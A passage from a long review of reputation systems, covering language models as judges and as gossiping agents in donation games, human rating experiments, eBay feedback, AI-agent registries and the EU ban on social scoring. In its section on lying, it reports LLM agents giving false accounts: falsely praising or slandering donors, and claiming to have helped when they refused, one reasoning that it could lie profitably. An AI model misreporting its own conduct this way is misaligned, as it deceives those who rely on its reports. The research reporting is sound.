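Whoever picks a language model to run a reputation list therefore also picks a norm, and can change it by accident. Llama 3.1 8B approves of refusing to help a bad recipient in 1 per cent of scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B in 83 per cent, so the two must give different verdicts in at least 81 per cent of them. An operator who replaced the 8B model with the 70B model as a routine upgrade would turn most justified refusals from an offence into a credit, even though nobody on the list had changed their behaviour.

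An operator could try to set the norm with instructions. The researchers tested four on a subset of models, and two had fairly consistent effects. Asking the models whether the verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal made them stricter towards people who refuse. Telling them that verdicts influence others and that "our goal is to maximize cooperation" moved them towards Scoring.

For a public institution, the second instruction backfires. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62 to 87 per cent, and its approval of refusing to help them fell from 70 to 44 per cent. According to the study's equations, discriminators under a public list go from 0.04 points ahead of an unconditional cooperator to 0.04 points behind. The model treated the goal as an instruction to praise help and condemn refusal, as most people probably would.

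The other two instructions affected the models differently. When asked to imagine what it would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 became much more forgiving of refusals to help bad recipients, while Llama 3.1 8B became harsher overall. When asked what would happen if everybody judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B approved of only 2 per cent of donors who helped a good recipient, down from 85 per cent. Under that norm, nearly everybody would soon have a bad reputation. None of the four instructions changed Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements much.

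None of these instructions stated the norm itself. An operator could write the four cells of Stern Judging into the prompt, or into a few lines of ordinary code. A language model would be useful for working out from messages, receipts and complaints whether somebody had helped, and whether they could have. Each of the 43,200 prompts already states whether the donor helped, so the study measures how models evaluate known facts but not how well they establish them.

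### Agents that gossip

Language models can also play the game. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had nine language-model agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted, rational and concerned only with its own payoff, with each round worth 99 per cent of the one before. It did not mention norms or include an instruction to cooperate.

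Each encounter then went as follows.

1. The donor saw its own past encounters and the full log of earlier messages, and chose to help or refuse.
2. The recipient, the only witness, picked one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a public message of up to 150 words about the donor.
3. The program added the message permanently to a log that every agent could read.

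No two agents met twice, so none could repay a favour directly. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each agent decided whether to help only four times per run. The researchers repeated each set-up five times with each of eight models. The table gives the share of encounters in which one agent helped the other, and the last three columns show variations on the main experiment.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Written gossip, donors also report |
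|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% | 71% |

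Gossip raised cooperation in every case, mostly from nothing. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models in the table as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the others as chat models. They argue that reasoning models respond to incentives and are not inherently uncooperative. When the prompt announced that the game would end after round 36, three of the four reasoning models refused every time despite the gossip, and o4-mini helped in 2 per cent of encounters. GPT-4o mini still helped in 96 per cent. (The other games also stopped after 36 rounds, but the agents had been told they would go on indefinitely.)

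The value of future rounds had a similar effect. When each round was worth a tenth of the one before, below the 1/5 at which a good reputation becomes worth maintaining, DeepSeek's reasoning mode never helped and o4-mini almost never did. Kimi-K2 helped about half the time, which fits the argument less well. GPT-4o mini helped every time, and cooperation from such an agent is weak evidence about the reputation system around it.

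Zhu and colleagues also built a small market with six sellers and six buyers, in which low-quality goods were cheaper to produce and buyers could leave public reviews. Among agents using DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. GPT-4o mini agents earned about the same with reviews as without.

### A shared log with separate readers

The researchers call their system decentralised. No agent has authority over the others, and each decides for itself what to make of a message. But according to the prompt, all messages are "publicly logged and visible to all agents", so every agent receives every report unaltered. In the terms used for institutions, this is a broadcast with Q = 1 in which the recipient acts as judge and readers may overrule the verdict.

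The shared log differs in the same way from the gossip studied by Kawakatsu and colleagues, where opinions pass from person to person and agreement takes many rounds. The agents here begin with a common record, and all nine run on the same language model, so they also tend to interpret it similarly. The design therefore builds in most of the agreement that private assessors lack. Whoever maintained the log would also hold a powerful position, since they could delete or alter messages.

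The experiment with binary signals is the most useful part for the question of agreement. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, o4-mini agents helped 20 per cent of the time if the prompt did not define the digits, and 99 per cent of the time if it defined 1 as positive and 0 as negative. Everybody could see the same digits in both versions, so a public record was not enough without an agreed way to read it.

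Zhu and colleagues also conclude that even agreed binary signals cannot replace written gossip, because four models did worse with them. With five runs per set-up, the data don't support this conclusion. None of the four declines is larger than about 1.2 times its standard error, and DeepSeek's chat mode did slightly better with the binary signals.

The researchers prove that public gossip can support cooperation if agents value the future enough, using a strategy in which donors refuse to help anyone a recipient has ever reported for refusing. Recipients report every refusal, including justified ones, so the strategy has the same weakness as Scoring. A donor does better by helping a known defector than by being reported for refusing, so the threat against defectors isn't credible. Unlike a single digit, a written message could avoid this problem because it can include whom the donor refused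 and why. The published results group messages by the donor's action but not by the recipient's record, so it is unclear whether the agents excused justified refusals.

Zhu and colleagues also compared having a log with having none, and did not test an appointed judge or gossip passed privately from agent to agent. They describe two earlier systems that take different approaches. Vallinder and Hughes gave language-model agents central access to records of each other's conduct. Ren and colleagues had agents update explicit scores through encounters and gossip, with some altruists present from the start. To isolate the effect of a central monitor, an experiment would have to keep the model, the game and the number of observed acts the same, and change only who issues the verdict.

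### Whether lying pays

Agents could lie, and some did. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. A Qwen agent accused a donor that had just helped it of defecting, and urged everyone to withhold help from that donor. In the main experiment, such messages were too rare to stop cooperation.

The researchers then added two colluders who always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most of the models, honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents who kept refusing. But the experiment didn't include subtler liars. An agent who helped reliably and slandered only a competitor would leave much less evidence.

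Letting donors post their own account of each encounter did more damage. Llama 4 Maverick agents helped in 15 per cent of encounters and reported truthfully in 15 per cent, which suggests that they lied about almost every refusal. Qwen agents never helped, but claimed to have helped about two times in three. One reasoned that, with no track record yet, conflicting reports would leave others uncertain, so it could keep its point and lie about it. Zhu and colleagues write that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models under these conditions. It did in five of the eight, but in the other three cooperation fell from between 69 and 94 per cent to 22 per cent or less.

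They also report that dishonest models earned less. This compares a population of liars with a population of honest agents, so it shows that a group earns less when everybody lies. The self-report experiment cannot show whether one liar gains among honest agents, because all the agents in a group run on the same model.

Witnesses have less motive to lie, but also little motive to tell the truth. In the researchers' proof, a recipient reports honestly because what she writes about the donor does not affect her future payoff, but for the same reason she would lose nothing by lying.

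### Learning to gossip from reward alone

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained a small neural network entirely on its own payoff, with no language model and no background knowledge of what praise means. The network chooses how much to help and what signal to send about donors who have dealt with it, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such an agent has difficulty learning because the consequences of its acts are indirect. Helping Mei changes what Mei signals, which changes how Wei treats the agent several encounters later. The agent therefore fits its own models of how each of the others acts and signals, using only what it can observe. It then calculates how a slight change in its behaviour would affect everyone's reputations and, through them, its own reward, and adjusts in the direction that increases that reward.

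In the main test, the agent faced two players with fixed rules: one always defected, and the other helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The agent learned whom to help and whom to praise, and earned about 99 per cent of the payoff in a full-cooperation benchmark. Agents trained with two standard methods of trial-and-error learning ended up helping almost nobody.

When no two players met again, the figure fell to 79 per cent. The agent still chose its actions according to reputation, but it now sent the same signal about everyone, so its gossip carried no information. Praising the cooperative player had been worthwhile mainly because that player might later help the agent in return. Without repeat meetings, the reward affected the agent's signals a fifth as strongly.

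This agrees with the proof of Zhu and colleagues. Together they raise the problem that self-interested agents who never meet again have little reason to report accurately, which the gossip models avoid by assuming that people pass on what they think. The language-model agents mostly reported accurately anyway, perhaps because they learned from human writing to thank helpers and complain about refusals. That habit might not last if such agents were trained further to maximize their own earnings. An institution that pays its members to observe at least gives them a reason to do so.

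Lin and colleagues tested a single learner against opponents that never learn. They found that their method still worked with up to 30 players. Their results show how well an agent can fit into an existing reputation system, but not whether a population of such agents would create or maintain one.

### Responding to a displayed score

An institution also needs agents to act on the scores it publishes. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, propose two tests of this in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma between strangers. The first shows the agent a high, medium or low public score for its opponent, along with a short history of the opponent's moves, and measures how much more often it cooperates with high scorers than with low ones. The second tells the agent either that its choice will be recorded and shown to future opponents or that it is anonymous.

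The first test is strict because defecting in a single round gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a pure payoff maximiser would ignore the score. If cooperation varies with the score, the model either follows the social cue for its own sake or acts as if there will be later rounds.

Across their whole benchmark, which also covers repeated games and groups, Jung and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-following models often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. Reasoning models gave too much weight to immediate payoffs, though several reciprocated more when briefly reminded to consider the total over all rounds. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* received such a reminder in every prompt, which may explain why reasoning models were among the most cooperative gossipers there. The models named in *SODE* are also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

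Neither test measures adherence as the theory defines it. The first test shows the score and the history together, so an agent that trusted only the history could still pass. To tell which one an agent follows, the test would have to pair a good score with a record of refusals, or the reverse.

### Prior knowledge and later models

Language models' training data covers the prisoner's dilemma, and probably indirect reciprocity. The prompts in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* name the donation game, and in the main runs they also explain how to look for an equilibrium. Some agents justified their choices by citing the one-shot deviation principle, a standard method for checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium. These agents may be repeating a known solution instead of finding one.

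Zhu and colleagues checked part of this by removing the explanation of equilibria. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated fully. Cooperation fell from 94 to 58 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 73 to 46 for Kimi-K2, but rose from 60 to 91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers conclude that the explanation isn't critical. That is fair for the strongest models, but shifts of about 30 points in both directions show how unstable the weaker ones are. The researchers acknowledge that the agents' grasp of praise and blame comes from their training data. A game with unfamiliar names and without words such as "cooperate" would better test whether agents can work out a reputation system for themselves.

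The prompts in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* describe everyday situations and don't mention a game, so textbook knowledge is less of a concern there. The paper's age is a bigger concern, because companies have replaced most of the 21 models, and the differences between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or among the Llama models, leave no basis for guessing their successors' norms. But the method is easy to repeat because it uses short questions with one-word answers. Anybody planning to let a language model judge people could run the same 43,200 prompts on the exact version and instructions they intend to use, and do so again before every update.

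## Experiments with people and reputation systems in use

People also apply a norm when they judge others, and researchers can measure it much as they did for language models. Researchers can also observe what people do with real money, both in the laboratory and in markets where strangers rely on public ratings.

### How people judge a refusal

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 online participants in Japan to rate donors in a game where recipients get three times what a donor gives. Participants first chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, which placed them in one of two otherwise meaningless groups. Each then rated 16 donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The donors differed in whether they had given, whether they belonged to the participant's group, and whether the recipient did. The recipient had given in either all or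 none of the last five rounds.

Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. Donors who helped a good recipient scored only about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one. So the recipient's reputation mattered mostly when participants judged a refusal. But refusing a bad recipient earned a neutral rating, not a good one. The participants' norm therefore fell between Scoring and Simple Standing, as did the norms of most of the 21 language models.

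A list that shows only "good" or "bad" has to count a neutral rating as one or the other. If neutral counts as bad, discriminators lose standing for refusing to help defectors, as they do under Scoring. If it counts as good, they keep their standing. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore chooses the norm, even if the public supplies every rating.

Tateishi and Imada expected people to pay more attention to the recipient's reputation when judging their own group. They found this only for donors who had helped, whose ratings depended on the recipient's reputation by 6 points more in the participant's own group than in the other group. For refusals, the group made no clear difference. Participants also gave somewhat higher ratings, by about 4 points, when donor and recipient both belonged to their own group. This bias is small, but the groups were based only on taste in paintings, and groups with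 a history of conflict might judge each other quite differently.

The participants also said whether they would give money to each donor. They were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, with odds about three times as high. None of the four norms would produce this. Tateishi and Imada suggest that Japanese participants may dislike people who seem too generous, such as those who gave five times in a row. But the participants were also much more willing to give to donors who had helped such a person, which a dislike of generosity doesn't explain. Whether the donor had helped or refused, participants were more willing to give if the recipient had a good record. The choices were hypothetical and the analysis exploratory, so the result may not replicate. If it does, an institution that collects people's ratings of each other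 can't assume that they will act on those ratings.

Earlier experiments, which Tateishi and Imada review, give conflicting results on how much people care whom a donor refused. Milinski and colleagues found that showing players whom a defector had refused did not change how they treated defectors. In an experiment by Ule and colleagues, about twice as many conditional helpers considered only the donor's action as considered both the donor's and the recipient's. Several other groups found that people excuse justified refusals but ignore the recipient when the donor has helped. Memory may explain some of these differences. Milinski's participants had to keep track of others while playing the game, whereas those in the 2026 study judged one displayed case after another. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a public list that shows the recipient's standing next to each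 act would bring people's judgments closer to the norms that work best in theory.

### When a comment contradicts the record

The gossip models assume that people believe what others tell them. *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 14 groups of nine students. The students could give each other money and wrote short comments about how others had behaved. At different points they saw a partner's past decisions, a comment about the partner, or both. Sommerfeld writes in his doctoral thesis, *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View* (2008), that the comments were truthful, that readers understood them as intended, and that people gave more after reading a positive one.

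The experimenters then wrote some comments themselves and showed them alongside the partner's actual record. According to Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth*, a news report on the experiment, students gave 62 per cent of the time when they saw only the record, 75 per cent when a positive comment accompanied it, and 50 per cent when a negative one did. Positive comments even led students to give to partners who had never given anything.

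These comments contained no new facts, since the students could read the whole record themselves. In the models of adherence, a player follows either the broadcast or their own assessment. The students did something in between, and a false comment could influence them as easily as a true one. So the ability to check a verdict may protect people from a bad judge less than the models imply. We can't tell from this experiment whether an official list would influence people more or less than a comment from an anonymous student.

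In a follow-up, *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) tested whether several comments are more reliable than one. They had 132 students play in groups of 12. A gift cost the donor 1.25 euros and gave the recipient 2 euros, so b/c was only 1.6. After six rounds of giving, each student read the full record of someone they had not dealt with and described that person in up to 50 characters. Each student then met one partner three times without knowing that it was the same person. They saw the partner's record in one meeting, a single comment in another, and comments from three people in the other. The table gives values from the lines the researchers fitted to the results.

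| What the donor saw | Donors who gave if the partner had given once in six rounds | Donors who gave if the partner had given every time |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

Reading three comments about a partner led students to distinguish generous partners from selfish ones more sharply than reading the partner's record did. The commenters had all read that same record and knew nothing else about the partner, so any real difference comes from reading other people's interpretations. Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that people prefer not to depart from their group's opinion. The paper's fitted line for three comments accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, but that line and the one for the record are each fitted to only six averages, and the trend for the record could be due to chance. The comparison is therefore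 weaker than it looks in the paper.

The students mostly went with the majority when comments conflicted. They gave 32 per cent of the time after two negative comments and one positive, 47 per cent after one of each, and 71 per cent after two positive and one negative. One false comment among several accurate ones therefore has a limited effect. Unexpectedly, about half of the students still gave after three negative comments, but very few students were in that position.

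The researchers acknowledge that nobody in the experiment gained anything by lying. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* claims in its title that the gossiper's motive matters. The experiment also left out information about refusals. The records showed how often people had given but not whom they had refused, so a justified refusal looked the same as any other. The students therefore had to judge each other much as they would under Scoring, whatever norm they preferred.

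The students gave 59 per cent of the time in the first six rounds, although a good reputation was not worth very much. Based on the slopes behind the table, one more gift on someone's record brought in between 17 and 27 cents at each later meeting, so it took five to seven meetings to recover the 1.25 euros the gift cost. A gift in the sixth round could not earn back its cost, because donors saw genuine information about the giver in only three more rounds. The students probably didn't know this, and may have been following habits from outside the laboratory, where dealings between people usually last longer than 17 rounds. The models' most important predictions concern what happens after many rounds of people copying whoever does best, so an experiment this short can't show whether Scoring would eventually collapse among the students, though it can show that people reward generosity.

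In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, participants passed on information about who had behaved selfishly, and others used it to exclude those people, who responded by cooperating afterwards. By contrast, the people excluded by the biased list in the earlier example stopped helping because nothing they did could restore their reputation. Exclusion can improve behaviour, but probably only if those excluded can regain their standing.

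### A credit registry in the laboratory

No central body kept the records as part of the game in any of these experiments. In *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, Brown and Zehnder (2007) set up a laboratory market in which participants lent and borrowed money, and nobody could force a borrower to repay. They ran it with and without a public registry through which lenders shared information about borrowers, and with and without the option for a lender and borrower to deal with each other repeatedly.

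Lending collapsed when there was no registry and borrowers could not deal with the same lender repeatedly. Brown and Zehnder, in their 2006 working paper of the same title, attribute this to lenders' well-founded fear that borrowers would not repay. With a registry, borrowers repaid substantially more often, because they expected a good record to help them get later loans. Where lenders and borrowers could form lasting relationships, the registry barely affected repayment, since borrowers who wanted another loan from the same lender already had a reason to repay.

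This is good causal evidence that a central record can make strangers cooperate, because the researchers changed nothing in the market except the registry. It also fits the result from the models of divided populations, where a society-wide list added little if people mostly dealt with others who already shared their opinions.

But the experiment leaves out most of what makes judgment difficult. Whether someone repaid a loan is a plain fact, while the institutions in the models have to decide whether a refusal was justified. A lender who turns away a known defaulter doesn't risk her own reputation. The experiment also compares shared information with no shared information, so it can't separate the value of agreement from the value of knowing more.

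### How eBay's buyers learned to keep quiet

The online marketplace eBay shows what can go wrong when raters have something to lose. A buyer on eBay pays first and has to trust the seller to send the goods. Until spring 2007, each could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published every rating immediately. A trader's score was the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one, and everybody saw the same score. In the models' terms, this was a public broadcast with the traders as assessors.

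Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. They also advised eBay on how to improve its rating system. About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have left a rating in 49 per cent of transactions, but both did in 64 per cent. Sellers rated 87 per cent of the buyers who had already rated them and 51 per cent of those who had not.

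Much of this reciprocity was friendly, since a seller could offer a good rating in the hope of getting one back. But it also made complaints risky, because a seller could retaliate. Where both sides left a neutral or negative rating or later withdrew one, the seller had rated second more than 85 per cent of the time. Sellers who returned a negative rating typically did so within a day, but they took about three days to rate a buyer who had rated them positively. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

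In data from just after the 2007 change, Bolton and colleagues found that when the most dissatisfied buyers left an open negative rating, sellers gave them a negative rating in return 47 per cent of the time. When these buyers left an open positive rating and complained only through a new anonymous channel, sellers rated them negatively 0.4 per cent of the time. A bad rating could do a buyer lasting harm, because about two thirds of traders both bought and sold, and the score combined both roles.

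Actual retaliation was rare, at about 1 per cent of the transactions in which both sides left a rating, but people seldom need to carry out a threat that works. Two thirds of the 742,829 users examined had a perfect record, and four fifths had more than 99 per cent positive ratings. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood, based partly on which users left no rating, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21 per cent of transactions. An eBay seller could get a good rating by threatening the buyer, without the bribe that a defector has to pay for a good verdict in the models of bribery.

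### Agreement on an uninformative score

An invented example shows how much information is lost when disappointed buyers stay silent. A careful seller disappoints 2 per cent of her buyers and a careless one disappoints 20 per cent. If every buyer reports honestly, 98 and 80 per cent of their ratings are positive, and anyone can tell the sellers apart. If nine out of ten disappointed buyers say nothing, the figures become 99.8 and 97.6 per cent. Every visitor still sees the same two figures, so there is no disagreement, but a careless seller with 40 ratings has on average only one bad one.

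The donation game shows when this becomes fatal to cooperation. Suppose everybody follows one public list under Stern Judging, and the list is accurate except that a share h of refusals go down as help, because the recipient is afraid to complain. Discriminators earn b − c and a lone defector earns hb, so defectors gain the advantage when

h > 1 − c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the list can miss up to 80 per cent of refusals before cooperation fails. People agree about everyone's reputation both above and below that threshold, because a broadcast removes disagreement but doesn't add the refusals the list missed.

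Buyers on eBay's American site left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating only 1.4 per cent of the time. If the 21 per cent estimate applied there, fewer than one disappointed buyer in ten complained, which would put eBay beyond the threshold, yet the market kept working. Mild disappointment is much less serious than fraud, and eBay also had a process for resolving disputes.

Fear of retaliation may also explain less of the inflation than these figures suggest. Amazon's German site effectively let only buyers rate, and 96 per cent of its ratings were still 4 or 5 out of 5. People are often lenient when they rate others, whatever the rules. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, gives the best comparison over time. In 2005 it began to hide each rating until both sides had submitted theirs or a deadline had passed. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from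 0.62 to 0.21, but the average ratings did not change significantly. This is convincing evidence that traders had been responding to each other, but much weaker evidence that they had been hiding many bad experiences.

(MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, also hid ratings at first, and nearly 19 per cent of its buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. But payment, postal services and local habits may differ too, so we can't credit the whole gap to the rating system.)

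### What changed when eBay changed the rules

Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies in the laboratory. One hid ratings until both sides had submitted them, as RentACoder did. The other kept the open ratings and added a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers could not see in time to respond.

In the experiment, 192 students traded for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a seller's product, and the winner paid before the seller chose its quality. Full quality cost the seller 100 units and was worth between 100 and 300 to the buyer. Leaving a rating cost 1 unit. Each student traded under only one of the three systems.

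| Result | Open ratings | Hidden until both rate | Open, plus detailed rating by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Lowest score at which buying paid off | 6 | 1 | 1 |
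| Gain in total value over open ratings | – | 16% | 27% |

Both remedies made a good score more informative. Hiding the ratings also removed a reason to leave them, and sellers in particular stopped doing so. The extra rating avoided this because traders kept exchanging friendly open ratings alongside it. Only the extra rating produced a statistically significant gain, of 27 per cent. But each system had only eight independent groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain from hidden ratings.

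Four buyers in five paid to leave a rating. If everyone had been selfish and known that everyone else was too, nobody would have paid, and sellers would have delivered nothing. This partly answers the worry from the experiments with learning agents that someone who will never meet a partner again has no reason to report on them, although the drop in sellers' ratings shows that some people report for what they get back. The students weren't simply honest by nature either, since under all three systems quality fell towards zero in the last few rounds, when a good reputation was about to become worthless. The models predict this fall, but it is also a reason for caution about short experiments, because what people do near the end of a game is weak evidence about an institution with no end date.

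In spring 2007, eBay adopted the second remedy. Buyers could rate sellers from 1 to 5 on the accuracy of the description, communication, speed of shipping and shipping charges. The site showed only averages, and only after a seller had received at least ten ratings, so sellers could not tell which buyer had given which rating.

The open ratings hardly changed, but the new anonymous, detailed ratings were less flattering. Most sellers had a perfect open record, and very few had a perfect detailed one. Some buyers used the new ratings to say what they would not say openly. About 15 per cent of those who gave the lowest detailed ratings still left a positive open rating, as did 30 per cent of those who gave the second lowest. Even with anonymity, low ratings were rare, with 1s and 2s making up slightly less than 2 per cent of detailed ratings.

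Bolton and colleagues report that after eBay introduced detailed ratings, sellers with good ones became more likely to sell their goods, and sellers with poor ones less likely. This was the most important field result, since a reputation system is only useful if people act on it. EBay asked the researchers to keep the figures confidential, so readers can't judge the size of the effect. EBay had introduced the ratings in some countries about two months before the rest, which would have allowed a comparison with markets that did not yet have them.

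Anonymity protects dishonest critics as well as honest ones, because a seller who can't see individual ratings can't dispute them. Neither the experiment nor the field data measured this effect. An AI-run institution would also have to choose between protecting its sources and letting sellers dispute individual ratings. Threats wouldn't affect the AI, but it would depend on the people involved for information about most transactions, and they would still fear each other if it revealed its sources.

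### From one market to a society

These results come from students, paid online workers and people who chose to trade on a website. EBay users who disliked its ratings could leave, so the data may be missing the people the system served worst. Residents of a town with a single official list could not opt out. People who expect ratings to treat them unfairly may also never join, which would make any voluntary system look fairer than a compulsory one.

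The studies also measured a narrow range of outcomes. The eBay study measured prices, quality and sales, and Brown and Zehnder measured lending and repayment. None of the studies measured whether knowing that a central body tracks reputations affects friendships or charity, or makes people lose the habit of judging for themselves.

A proper test of the main theoretical claim would randomly assign similar communities to private judgment, organised gossip or a central list, and follow them for years. None of the experiments here comes close to that. The RentACoder evidence comes from one rule change on one site, and other things may have changed in the same months. The evidence from people therefore supports parts of the mechanism, such as the effect of a public record on repayment, much better than it supports any choice between institutions for a whole society.

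### Registries for AI agents

AI agents that buy services from each other have the same problem as strangers on eBay, and developers have proposed a similar solution. ERC-8004 is a draft standard from 2025 for Ethereum, a public blockchain that many computers maintain jointly. It describes three registries: one for agents' identities, one for ratings of their work, and one for independent checks of that work. An agent's clients, who may be people or other agents, write the ratings, and anyone can read them.

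The standard sets out how to store ratings but does not specify who should combine them into an overall judgment. Readers can ask for a summary of the ratings from clients they select, or use a score that another service computes. This makes the standard closer to the shared log in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* than to an institution that broadcasts one reputation. No single operator can rewrite the record, but two readers who trust different clients can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, so private assessment can return even though everyone has access to the same data.

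Readers need to be selective because false clients are easy to create. According to the draft, someone could set up many accounts and use them to inflate an agent's reputation. An agent with 20 bad ratings and no good ones needs 980 invented good ones to show 98 per cent approval. A program could produce these quickly, though it would take a large conspiracy for people to do the same. Counting only well-known clients keeps out most of the false ratings, but it gives those clients considerable power and makes it hard for newcomers' experiences to count.

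Retaliation could return too. A public blockchain shows which account posted each rating. If that account belongs to an agent looking for customers, the agent has the same reason not to complain as an eBay buyer who also sells. An agent could complain from a new account, but readers would have no reason to believe the complaint.

A specification for a registry is not evidence that the registry makes agents behave better. Testing this would require comparing similar agents with and without access to the ratings, as Brown and Zehnder did with borrowers. Counts of registered agents or posted ratings would not be enough, since one person can produce thousands of either.

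### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans social scoring by AI systems, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including characteristics that the system infers or predicts. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities.

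Scoring people in this way becomes illegal only if the score leads to them being treated unfavourably in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

People readily use a reputation earned in one setting to make decisions in another, which the first condition rules out. At the end of the 2008 gossip experiment, the students played a different game, in which they could send money to a partner and hope to get some back. They sent more to partners with good comments about their past giving. This was reasonable, because students who had given more in the earlier rounds also tended to return more in the new game. An AI system that used someone's record of helping neighbours to decide whether they could rent a flat would draw a similar inference, and would probably break the law even if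 the inference were sound.

The ban restricts a list much less if the list is used only within the activity it covers. An AI system could rate sellers by how they treat buyers and remove persistent cheats from the same marketplace. It could also run a neighbourhood help scheme in which people who never help go to the back of the queue. Lenders may use AI to assess whether someone is likely to repay, though the Act classes most such systems as high-risk and imposes separate duties on them. The ban protects people, so a registry that rates only AI agents appears to fall outside it, unless somebody uses an agent's score against its owner.

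The second condition applies to the norms themselves. In the donation game, a donor who refuses a good recipient deprives them of 5 points and then loses about 5 points herself when the next donor refuses her, which looks proportionate. Permanent exclusion for one refusal would look disproportionate, as would a list that kept the same 10 per cent of people in bad standing whatever they did. Stern Judging is harder to defend because it also marks people down for helping someone in bad standing. Withdrawing support from a resident for being kind to an outcast would be difficult to justify. Simple Standing does not penalise such help. It is still uncertain how courts will apply these words to a real reputation system.

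The ban does little to limit the concentration of power. As long as the resulting treatment is related and proportionate to the original conduct, the ban doesn't limit how many people may depend on one list, require a second judge, or stop an operator from changing the norm with a routine upgrade. It also applies only to AI systems, so a committee that kept the same list by hand would fall under other laws.
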